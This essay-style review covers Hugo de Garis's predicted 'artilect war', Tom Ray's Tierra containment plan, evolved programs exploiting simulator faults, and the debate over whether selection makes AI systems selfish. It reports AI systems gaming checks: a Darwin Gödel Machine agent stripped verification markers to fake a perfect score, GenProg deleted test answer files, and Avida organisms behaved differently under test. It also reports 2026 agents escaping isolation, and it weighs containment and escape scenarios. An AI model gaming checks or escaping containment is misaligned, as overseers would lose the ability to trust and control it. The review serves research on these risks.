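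Goertzel gave a better reason for doubt. He did not expect another world war, but thought that if one came, it would be about familiar things such as religion, money and national pride. He did think the conflict between supporters and opponents of artificial intelligence was real and would matter for a century, "though probably in a more complex manner than de Garis envisions".

De Garis could reply that his forecast already included money and national rivalry, since he expected the United States and China to compete over soldier robots, but that rivalry would produce a different war from the one he predicted. Two governments racing to build better machines are both on the Cosmist side, and Terrans would live in both countries. De Garis's war would require people to care more about whether to build artilects than about their nation, and Goertzel had good historical reasons to doubt that they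 would.

### Kurzweil's alternative

Ray Kurzweil agreed with de Garis that machines would far surpass people in the twenty-first century, but he expected people to merge with them. He expected machines to match people by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his prediction that merging with machines will have made people effectively a billion times more intelligent by 2045. According to *I Robot*, a press profile of Kurzweil, he thought that by the middle of the century people could keep up only by merging.

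If everyone merged with the machines, no separate species would remain to threaten humanity, and no Terrans would be left. Kurzweil's website published de Garis's article on gods and exterminators in 2001, and the two men later argued about the question in a BBC programme, *Human V2.0*. In an essay reposted on a blog as *The Coming Artilect War* (2012), de Garis wrote that he differed "sharply" with Kurzweil, whose forecast he considered over-optimistic.

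De Garis's answer, as Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* summarises it, was that "a sizable proportion of humanity" will not accept becoming cyborgs. He had argued in 2008 that seeing more and more Cyborgs in daily life would alarm the Terrans and make them attack sooner. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he returned to his example of a baby with a tiny computer in its brain and said that it was "no longer human".

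This answer has some force because, by Kurzweil's own figure of a billionfold increase, the original mind would contribute only about a billionth of the result. He could reply that people would change gradually and feel like themselves throughout, much as adults do not think they have replaced the children they once were.

Even if Terrans rejected that reply, de Garis would still need to explain why refusing to merge leads to war. The Amish decline much modern technology without attacking those who use it. Terrans would have a stronger motive to fight, because the Cyborgs might come to hold all the power, and people sometimes fight when they expect to be at someone else's mercy. But they might instead settle for laws that protected them. De Garis was right that merging would not automatically keep the peace, but Kurzweil's argument requires only that enough people merge, or tolerate those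 who do, to leave few willing to fight.

### Cosmism as religion and as ideology

De Garis called Cosmism a religion for scientists, and Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, took the comparison seriously. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he read *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalypse. He found that several authors who wrote about robotics and artificial intelligence, including Moravec and Kurzweil, followed the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. Both the ancient and modern writers feel trapped in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and believe that people will need new bodies to live there. For the modern writers, the flaws are slow brains and short lives, and computers provide the new bodies.

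De Garis's work fits the apocalyptic pattern in many ways. He despised the "puny" human lifespan, described artilects as gods and foresaw a final battle between two irreconcilable camps. But in an apocalypse the faithful are normally promised salvation, and de Garis offered none. His Cosmists might win the war and then be killed by the gods they had built. Only the Cyborgs hope to reach heaven themselves, and he thought their plan would make the war more likely.

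Geraci's reading helps explain why the story attracted so much attention, and why de Garis felt "religious awe" at work he thought might kill billions. But a prediction can resemble a religious story and still come true, so the arguments about self-modifying machines and first strikes need separate answers.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a more political criticism of Cosmism. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, modern cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a paper published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, they argue that these ideologies overlap, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and let their followers use the threat of human extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects.

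They mean Goertzel's Cosmism, which he set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) as a hopeful outlook in which people merge with technology, create new minds and spread through space. De Garis used the word for one side of a dispute, the people who want artilects built despite the risk, whether or not they have heard the term. A follower of Goertzel's philosophy would probably count as one, but might insist on far more caution than de Garis's Cosmists do.

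Gebru and Torres could still easily criticise de Garis, because he thought that never building artilects would be a greater tragedy than losing the human species. Their charge that such thinkers use extinction to justify their projects applies less well to him, because he publicised the danger partly so that humanity could decide to stop him, although he continued his work in the meantime.

Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the grouping treats very different philosophies as a single movement. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh called it a conspiracy theory that ignores how far the philosophies contradict one another. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that he had "never in my life met a cosmist" but was apparently great friends with them. The Extropians' treatment of de Garis supports these objections a little, since sharing his interest in superhuman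 machines did not lead them to accept his plans or his prediction of war. But Gebru and Torres could answer that members of a movement often quarrel, and that how much they assume in common matters more.

### The response to Ray

WIRED introduced Ray's plan for the internet several months before he published his formal proposal. Gordy Slack (1994), in *Revolution in A-Life Evolution*, reported that volunteers would receive a tool for watching the organisms on any computer in the reserve. Ray hoped that a "reverence for life" would be enough reward for most volunteers. Slack addressed the danger in a parenthesis, writing that Ray would build a virtual network inside the real one so that his creatures could not escape and devour their host computers. The article quoted only Ray, so readers could not tell how far to trust this assurance.

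A Dutch essayist was more doubtful in 1996. The writer had created an animal in TechnoSphere, an online world that e-mailed its users about their creatures' lives. No news came for a week because the whole population was in hibernation until the organisers could find more memory. The essay describes Ray as unworldly rather than mad, and his plan as hopeless at a time when every computer owner was terrified of viruses. The essayist didn't want obscure things happening on a hard disk either, but was intrigued and wondered whether the internet might already be a wilderness where digital life was waiting for its chance.

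The essay exaggerates the plan, since Ray wanted to use only computers whose owners had installed Tierra, not the whole internet. But it correctly points out that better barriers would not have removed the need for volunteers to trust a stranger's assurance that they worked. Ray's website reported interest from many people with home computers, which suggests that the plan had some chance. He never released the software to them, so nobody found out how many would have installed it.

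Computer-security researchers had reason to be wary of the subject. Eugene Spafford of Purdue University, who had analysed the 1988 worm, asked in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994) whether computer viruses were alive. He compared them with Farmer and Belin's list of the properties of living things and concluded that they were close to qualifying but did not quite do so. That closeness disturbed him because people had developed viruses largely through vandalism, and he did not think an interest in artificial life excused putting other people's computers at risk.

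Spafford's objection applies fully to a program that copies itself on real machines without the owners' consent. It would have applied to Ray's original plan if a copy had escaped, which the group at Los Alamos had warned him could happen. The objection is much weaker against Network Tierra, which ran on a virtual machine that each owner had to install. The congestion of 1997 inconvenienced people who had not agreed to anything, but it was closer to a nuisance than an infection.

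The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich spent time among artificial life scientists at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. In *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), he argued that they built their own culture's ideas about creation, family and competition into their simulated worlds. When the programs behaved accordingly, in his view, the scientists could mistake those ideas for facts about life in general. Ray's vocabulary provided many examples. He wrote an "ancestor", "inoculated" the memory with it, and used a "reaper" to select which of its descendants died.

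This criticism leaves Ray's results intact, because the parasites did use their neighbours' code, whatever anybody called them. It is a stronger objection to his claim that the programs were alive and to the way he presented the network. People expect to protect what lives in a "biodiversity reserve", but they would expect to delete the same code if it were called a "self-copying program".

In *The relationship between matter and life*, published in *Nature*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2001) wrote that artificial evolution may have improved the turbines of the latest aeroplanes. But he said that neither artificial intelligence nor artificial life had made anything a person could confuse with a living organism "for more than an instant", and that artificial life could not match even the simplest organisms. He blamed this partly on the weak computers of the early years. Ray had already conceded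 much the same about Tierra, whose evolution always stalled.

### What later writers on AI safety made of them

De Garis wrote in his 2001 article that he was trying to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on "artilect ethics", and he bet that the artilect debate would be on everyone's mind within a few years. The debate took about two decades to arrive, and few people used his terms for it. Writers on AI safety still seldom cited de Garis or Ray in 2025 and 2026.

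De Garis appears more often in interviews and in arguments about transhumanism. Kris Notaro (2014) discussed his forecast in *Transhumanism: No Gigadeath War*, published on a transhumanist institute's website. *Countdown to Gigadeath*, an undated commentary hostile to transhumanism, calls his future the most gruesome that any transhumanist has imagined, and "also the most honest". The Lifeboat Foundation's 2026 interview summary treats him respectfully, as an early voice who is still undecided. When a commenter on a forum popular with AI-safety writers asked what members thought of the war he predicted, another replied that the burden of proof was on de Garis.

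That reply probably explains part of the neglect. AI-safety writers mostly ask how a machine might come to have harmful goals and how its builders could prevent or detect this. De Garis raised the question in 1990 but concluded that nobody could ever be sure of the answer, then spent most of his effort predicting how people would fight about it. Engineers have also built today's leading systems mainly by training large networks on data rather than evolving thousands of small modules, so his laboratory work has seemed less relevant.

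Ray's containment plan looks closer to the concerns of AI safety, because it describes in detail how to confine programs that nobody fully understands, but AI-safety writers have made little use of it. They are more likely to know his name from a 2018 collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, which has roughly fifty authors, including Ray. They often cite the collection for its examples of programs that earned a high score without doing what their makers wanted.

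## Can evolving programs be kept inside the space made for them?

Ray argued in *Containment* (1995) that his organisms could not leave the reserve, because to a real computer they were only data and the simulator that ran them did not evolve. De Garis claimed that people could not reliably hold an artilect, a machine far more intelligent than they are, even by exiling it to a distant planet. They could both be right, because a simulator might hold any program about as capable as Tierra's organisms even if nothing could hold an artilect.

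Ray's and de Garis's claims would conflict if Ray's project succeeded. Ray hoped that evolution in the reserve might eventually produce intelligence, and he argued for containment without setting any limit on how clever an organism could become. De Garis could reply that a clever enough organism would look for mistakes in the simulator, or influence the people who came to study it.

Ray was more cautious when he wrote about artificial life in general. In *Living Together* (1995), he advised always confining freely evolving artificial entities, at least until people understood what the entities could do. He also wanted to restrict the peripheral devices such programs could use, since even a confined organism's interests might conflict with people's. His example was the film *Terminator 2*, in which military computers defend themselves with nuclear weapons they already control, and so have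 no need to escape. Ray expected more conflict with self-copying robots or molecules, which would share people's space and materials, and he urged their builders to work in specialised facilities. He also admitted that nobody had tested his belief that ordinary machine code is too brittle to evolve.

### Thompson's circuit

Containing something requires knowing how it can affect its surroundings. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described an evolved circuit that used effects its chip's designers had not intended anyone to use.

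Thompson worked with a chip from the same Xilinx series as de Garis, but he let a genetic algorithm set the chip's wiring directly and scored each circuit by what the real chip did (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours or pass them on, and a string of 1,800 bits determined what all 100 cells did.

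The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip, and many people thought the task impossible. A signal passes through a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, more than 200,000 times as long.

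The population was 50 circuits and the run lasted 5,000 generations. Each generation kept the best circuit unchanged and bred the other 49. In each test, the circuit received ten half-second tones, five of each kind in random order, and its score depended on how far its average output differed between the two. At five seconds a test, the tests alone would take about two weeks:

50 × 5,000 × 5 seconds = 1.25 million seconds ≈ 14.5 days.

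Thompson had earlier tried a cruder score, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a 1, but those experiments failed. The new score rewarded small improvements, so the circuits could improve gradually. The best of the first 50 random circuits produced 5 volts whatever the input, and the best circuit of generation 220 roughly copied its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

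Thompson then investigated which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path that could lead to the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires were on one. A program then held cells at constant values, one after another, and left each one fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells had to stay free, and some of those had no path to the output. Fixing one of these, in the top-left corner, only added stray pulses or a short delay. But fixing another, near the bottom right, badly damaged the circuit, although no neighbouring cell used the result it computed.

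These cells must have affected the others through something other than the normal wiring. Thompson suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring components, but did not establish which. Digital circuit designers treat each gate as giving a 0 or a 1 and avoid arrangements in which that isn't true. The genetic algorithm had no such rule and kept whatever raised the score.

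The circuit also depended on its particular piece of silicon, though less than some retellings suggest. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. Outside that range, with a 60-watt bulb beside the chip or the windows open on a cool evening, the output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) therefore overstates the problem when it says the circuit worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions.

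Thompson's experiment is a good reason to distrust any claim that one part of a machine cannot affect another because no wire connects them. It is weaker evidence against Ray's simulator. The chip's physics directly affected the score in Thompson's experiment, so evolution could use it. In Tierra, a physical side effect matters to evolution only if it changes how many copies an organism makes, and an addition on the virtual machine gives the same answer whether the real chip is warm or cold. The main exception is speed, because Ray deliberately let his organisms sense how fast each computer was running. Also, nothing left Thompson's chip, and the hidden influence probably reached only the neighbouring cells.

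### Faults in simulators

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 first-hand anecdotes about evolution in computers, several about programs that exploited a faulty simulator. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good solution stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on it, the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

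The fault was an overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space a program has set aside for it. An eight-bit counter, for example, can hold numbers up to 255, and adding one more brings it back to 0. The evolved software produced forces so large that the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero. Zero force meant no stress, so software that would have destroyed a real aircraft got a perfect score.

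Karl Sims found a different fault when he evolved simulated swimming creatures. His simulator calculated motion in short steps using the Euler method, which in its simplest form assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. The resulting errors are small for slow movements and large for fast ones. For a weight bouncing on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (ωh)²,

where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight bounces. If ωh is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1 per cent over 100 steps. If the weight bounces ten times as fast, ωh is 0.1, and the energy grows to 2.7 times its original value. Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy and let them swim at impossible speeds.

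In a later project by Nick Cheney and colleagues, soft robots evolved to change how the simulator ran. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Robots with only a few cells evolved, and their lowest cells sank into the ground during the long time steps. The simulator then pushed these cells back up, so the robots vibrated across the floor.

Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the anecdotes are not evidence of how often this happens. But it has happened in very different systems, and it surprised experienced researchers.

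### Exploiting a simulator and leaving it

None of these creatures or controllers left its simulation. A program exploits a fault within a simulation when it makes the simulator calculate something the simulator's author did not intend, such as an impossible speed for a swimmer. It leaves the simulation when it makes the real computer do something other than run the simulator, such as execute the program's own code or write to memory outside the space set aside for it.

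Evolution is much more likely to find the first kind of fault. Each small increase in twitching makes a swimmer a little faster, so selection favours it, whereas a program halfway to escaping usually gains nothing. But similar mistakes can cause both kinds of fault. An overflow in Feldt's arithmetic produced a wrong number, while the overflow that the 1988 worm used let incoming data run as code, so a simulator with many faults of the first kind may well have some of the second.

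Some evolved programs have affected things outside themselves without breaking through any barrier. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. One experiment scored each program by how closely its output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, leaving the test nothing to compare, so that program and all its competitors received perfect scores. Ray's organisms could not have done this because his simulator gave them no access to the disk. The case supports his advice to restrict what evolving programs can reach.

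In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a candidate program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and so never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

A student competition in 1997 produced a case closer to Ray's comparison with e-mail. Programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, and one evolved player learned to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. The evolved player had only sent a move, which its opponents were supposed to treat as data.

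### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers now evolve programs with the help of language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text that can write computer code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prominent example. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help, but Zhang and colleagues used a test instead of a proof.

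Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent studies records of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it works and can still edit code.

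After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of faults in real software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model itself did not change. It made deliberate proposals in place of random mutations, rather like Farmer and Belin's giraffe that rewrites its offspring's genes.

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. They set strict time limits, restricted network access and recorded every change. The agents could not alter the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive, so, as in Tierra, the evolving programs ran inside a system that did not evolve.

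These agents were still harder to contain than the programs in Tierra's simulator, because they wrote Python and ran ordinary system commands. Code that escaped the sandbox could have worked elsewhere. The agents also relied on language models that companies provided over the internet, so they probably couldn't have worked without a network connection.

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. They were confident that their work "was never unsafe", but thought that scaled-up versions could be unsafe. Their finding is encouraging but limited, because the score rewarded programming, and an agent would have gained from leaving the sandbox only if something outside helped it with its tasks. They also attributed the work's safety partly to the limits of current language models, and the model that rewrote the agents dated from 2024.

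One agent did defeat a safeguard inside the sandbox. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop the language model from falsely reporting that it had used tools, as it sometimes did by inventing the result of a test it had not run. To detect this, the agent's code added markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the model imitated the record, it would copy the markers into its own text, where a hidden checking program could find them. After only two modifications, one agent got a perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers, which it had been instructed not to change. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them. Another agent reached 1.67 without cheating.

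The checking program was out of the agents' reach, but it relied on markers they could remove. Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated more often when they could see the checking code, so hiding it reduced the cheating but did not stop it.

Later systems leave less of the process fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. People who relied on the fixed procedure as a safeguard would lose it, though this does not give an agent control of its sandbox, which is a separate program.

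In 2026, AI agents under test got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into another company's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had trained the agents with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely, rather than evolving them as a population. The case supports de Garis's view that abler machines are harder to contain, but it is little evidence of whether mutation and selection alone would produce programs that escape.

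### What would settle the question

An experiment could largely settle the dispute for weak systems. Researchers would run self-copying programs in a virtual machine on a computer not connected to any other. A separate device would record whether any of them ever ran directly on the real processor or wrote outside its own block of memory. A single escape would refute Ray's claim that his kind of organism cannot get out.

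Many runs without an escape would support the more modest claim that escape is unlikely. If the chance of escape were 1 in 1,000 per run, there would be about a 95 per cent chance of at least one escape in 3,000 runs. So if none occurred, the researchers could be fairly confident that the chance per run was lower than 1 in 1,000, for programs of that kind in runs of that length.

Researchers could learn more by planting a fault on purpose. Suppose an organism can escape only by producing 32 particular bits. If getting some of them right brings no advantage, a random search needs about 4.3 billion attempts on average. If each correct bit brings extra copies and selection preserves it, evolution can find the bits one at a time, in about two attempts each, or 64 in all. By varying how many extra copies each correct bit brings, researchers could find out which faults evolution can use. Thompson's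 early failures suggest that the answer depends heavily on whether there is a gradual path.

These results would not apply to a very capable machine, because it would not have to search this way. It could read the simulator's code, work out all 32 bits and carry out a plan that brought no benefit until the last step. It might not need a fault if it could persuade someone to copy it to another computer. Its good behaviour during the experiment would not be reliable evidence that it was safe. Even simple digital organisms have evolved to act differently in a test environment, and a machine that understood it was being tested could do so deliberately. Yampolskiy (2022) reports that, according to the research literature, AI is impossible to contain in the long term, although no machine like de Garis's artilect yet exists to test this on.

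To test de Garis's claim directly, someone would have to build the machine he feared and put it behind a barrier he expected to fail. If the machine escaped, people might not be able to recapture it. If it stayed inside, the researchers would know only that their barrier had held that machine so far, and de Garis could say that the machine was not intelligent enough or was waiting for a better opportunity.

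## Would friendliness survive in a machine that evolves?

A machine that nobody can confine might still be harmless if it cares about people. De Garis doubted such care would last in a machine that could change its own "moral circuits". Ray expected breeders to tame wild digital organisms. Farmer and Belin hoped people could steer artificial life by choosing its drives while people still controlled its reproduction.

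These predictions differ in who they assume decides what gets copied. De Garis assumes nobody does, Ray assumes a breeder does, and Farmer and Belin assume people do at first and perhaps the organisms do later. Each prediction could therefore be right about its own case. Biologists also usually define domestication by who controls reproduction, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) explain in *The Selfish Machine?*. Animals are domesticated if people control their reproduction, and they "go feral" when they regain control of it. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates.

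### A small cost over many generations

Suppose that 99 per cent of the programs in a population are friendly, in that they give up processor time whenever a person needs it. This costs them 1 per cent of their copies, so a friendly program leaves 99 copies for every 100 that an unfriendly one leaves. The ratio of friendly to unfriendly programs starts at 99 to 1 and shrinks slightly in each generation:

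ratio after *n* generations = 99 × 0.99ⁿ

After about 460 generations, only half of the population is friendly, and after about 460 more, only 1 per cent is. Even if the unfriendly programs begin as one in a million, they make up half of the population after about 1,375 generations. Their starting number matters less than the size of the reproductive disadvantage that comes with being friendly.

| Copies lost by being friendly | Friendly share after 100 generations | Generations until half are friendly |
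|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 98.9 per cent | about 4,600 |
| 1 per cent | 97.3 per cent | about 460 |
| 5 per cent | 37 per cent | about 90 |
| 10 per cent | 0.3 per cent | about 44 |

A breeder can stop the decline by removing only some of the unfriendly programs. If friendly programs make 1 per cent fewer copies than unfriendly ones, she can keep the ratio between them steady by removing one in every 100 unfriendly programs before it copies itself. If she removes two in every 100, the share of friendly programs grows. If friendly programs make 10 per cent fewer copies, she has to remove ten in every 100 to keep the ratio steady. She has to tell the two kinds apart, because removing programs at random doesn't change the ratio.

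This takes 230 years if each of the 460 generations lasts six months, but 19 days if each lasts an hour.

### Breeding tame foxes

The best-known attempt to breed friendliness began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev tried to reproduce the domestication of animals by selecting silver foxes from fur farms for tameness. His colleague Lyudmila Trut continued the experiment after his death. Most of the foxes were aggressive or fearful when a person approached, but a few explored the person's gloved hand. According to *Human Social Evolution*, the experimenters bred from about the tamest 10 per cent of each generation. Several generations later, they had foxes that sought human contact. *Being a Dog*, a review of domestication, describes tests on hundreds of foxes and results collected over 60 years, including much lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

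A rule like this selects far more strongly than the small disadvantage in the worked example. If tameness varies along a bell curve, the tamest 10 per cent are on average about 1.75 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean. If their cubs inherit a quarter of that advantage, the average rises by about 0.44 standard deviations per generation. After ten generations at this rate, the average fox is tamer than practically any fox in the original population.

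Later researchers found that Belyaev's foxes came from captive-bred stock. *Fear and Foxes* traces some of their ancestors to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where fur farmers had kept foxes that bred well in captivity. *Human Social Evolution* says the foxes had already been bred in captivity for about 50 years, while *Being a Dog* says more than 50 generations and adds that farmers had selected for docility. On either account, Belyaev was continuing work that farmers had begun, so his results do not show how quickly people could tame a wild animal.

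Critics have also questioned what the experiment shows about the physical changes that came with tameness, such as floppy ears and curly tails. Many biologists think that domesticated species share a set of such changes, but *Fear and Foxes* calls the evidence for this problematic. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes the different cause named in its title. These criticisms matter for the history of dogs, but they don't undermine the main result, which is that breeding the friendliest foxes produced friendlier foxes.

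*Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review of fur farming, reports that domestication usually leaves an animal's behaviours in place but changes how easily they are triggered. When researchers bred junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to be less afraid of people, the birds became calmer but were as strongly motivated as ever to perch and bathe in dust. A tame fox may likewise still bite if provoked enough. A machine bred for tameness could pass every ordinary test and still behave badly in a situation its breeders had not tried.

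### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria met a related problem with Avida, a system of digital organisms similar to Tierra. Lehman and colleagues recount that, to stop his organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, he tested each mutant on its own and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked at first, but copying speeds in the main population later began to rise. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves under the test's conditions. Making the test more like the normal environment helped only partly. Ofria solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of organisms copied itself over time and removing those that outpaced their ancestors.

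Some mutants happened to behave differently when tested, and they left more descendants because Ofria didn't remove them. The organisms had no intentions and knew nothing about him. In the worked example, he was a breeder who could not recognise the programs he wanted to remove.

The foxes gave their breeders less trouble partly because they could reproduce only if someone picked them. Ofria's organisms copied themselves unless he intervened, so any variant that got past his test spread. His experiment is therefore a warning about letting programs copy themselves when breeders can only remove unwanted copies afterwards. It is weaker evidence about breeders who make every copy themselves, although they too can choose badly if their tests mislead them.

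### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, gave the pessimistic case its modern form. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, began with three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out for evolution by natural selection:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
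- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three. Companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. He then asked which systems would succeed. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a less careful rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when doing so helps and nobody will notice. It will tend to do better, so other companies will copy it. Similarly, a system that a company cannot easily switch off, because its daily operations depend on it, will outlast one that is easy to replace.

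Hendrycks called such behaviour "selfish" even if the system intends nothing, because it spreads the system's own information at the expense of people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word even to an AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that they understand less well. That may be dangerous, but it is not selfish in the ordinary sense of wanting something for oneself.

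Hendrycks also doubted that the reasons animals cooperate would lead machines to protect people. Animals often help others that can return the favour, but people would have little to offer far more capable machines. Animals also help their relatives, but an AI system's closest relatives would be other AI systems. A cleverer machine might be more moral, but he pointed out that people could rely on this only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and the machine acts on them.

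De Garis's argument required some versions of an artilect to die out, but he was unsure whether they would. Hendrycks, who doesn't mention or cite de Garis or Ray, gives a reason to expect that they would. He argues that companies and armies keep replacing their AI systems with more competitive ones. He adds that if AI systems could edit their own values, those that valued only spreading would tend to outcompete the rest.

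He did not think this outcome was certain. He proposed training systems to behave well, giving them an "artificial conscience" that blocks harmful actions, and inspecting their inner workings. He also suggested that groups of AI systems might restrain any one that sought power. Above all, he urged companies and governments to cooperate to end the competition between them. Reducing competition would help even if testing remained poor, because careful developers would be at less of a disadvantage when they built friendly machines.

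### Can competing companies be good breeders?

Hendrycks supported his argument with the Price equation, a general formula for how traits spread. If offspring are just like their parents, it reads:

change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with the number of copies ÷ average number of copies

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. When half the population in the worked example is friendly, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.01) = −0.0025 and the average number of copies is 0.995, so the friendly share falls by about a quarter of a percentage point in one generation. If a breeder gives the friendly programs the same advantage, their share rises by about as much. The equation applies to both cases, so it cannot show that selection will favour selfishness.

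Boudry and Friederich's main objection is similar. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too, and people have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient. In their view, Hendrycks used a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and then drew conclusions that hold only when no one guides the selection. They agree with him that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger. They also warn that domesticated machines could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to kill, as people have bred dogs to fight.

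Hendrycks had anticipated part of this objection. In an appendix, he argued that developers trying to beat their rivals have little real choice about what to select. He saw little point in distinguishing their choices from natural selection if they chose whatever kept them competitive.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make products safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers avoid a company whose aircraft crash. Hendrycks used the same industry as a model for AI regulation, noting that deaths in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95 per cent in 20 years. Both explanations depend on crashes being visible, so that passengers can respond, investigators can find the cause, and regulators can change the rules. A machine's lack of concern for people might stay hidden until it did something serious, and until then buyers could not select against it.

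Boudry and Friederich concede that engineers understand AI systems less well than aircraft, but they point out that farmers bred animals and crops successfully for centuries without knowing about DNA. They also mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. Breeders can select for a trait without knowing how it works, but they can also miss a dangerous one.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that deception cannot explain where an AI system's selfishness came from, because the system would have a reason to hide selfishness from its testers only if it was already selfish. This is right about deliberate deception, but Ofria's organisms evolved to evade his test without any motive. Boudry and Friederich do allow that deception could evolve gradually over many generations, but they expect designers to notice it and select against it. Ofria did notice, because he could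 measure copying speed outside his test. A developer would have no equally simple way to measure whether a machine cares about people.

### The dispute in 2026

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, such as Tierra, in which selection arises without them. They think that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it is as intelligent as a person, and that some current methods, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, are moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry described their paper and replied to it in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, parts of which also appear in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

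Boudry replies that people wrote the programming tests that decided which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had offspring. He is right that this was breeding. But one of the agents got a perfect score by cheating, so a score designed by people can still reward what they are trying to prevent.

Müller and colleagues' best objection is that developers breed AI systems for intelligence, which is what people rely on to stay in control of other species. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for size, and neither trait made them harder to control. The review of fur farming reports that domestication has changed animals' mental abilities only slightly, so fox breeders never had to manage animals that became much cleverer with every generation.

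Boudry replies that chess computers have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. This is good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire for power. It is much weaker evidence about a machine that knows it is being tested, because a chess program, as he and Friederich had themselves written, has no idea what it is or how people trained it.

Control may also pass from one breeder to many. Once a developer publishes the numbers that make up an AI system, anyone can copy and alter it. Müller and colleagues point out that the developer may select for obedience, while later users select for holding people's attention or getting past filters. Boudry replies that dogs had thousands of breeders too, and that if people breed harmful machines, the harm comes from human intentions rather than blind evolution.

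That reply does not address de Garis's worry that machines would stop caring about people. If buyers' choices give less scrupulous machines a 1 per cent advantage in each generation, scruples disappear as fast as they would under blind selection. Boudry is more convincing when he adds that breeders with different aims select for different traits, making it less likely that all machines will end up selfish in the same way.

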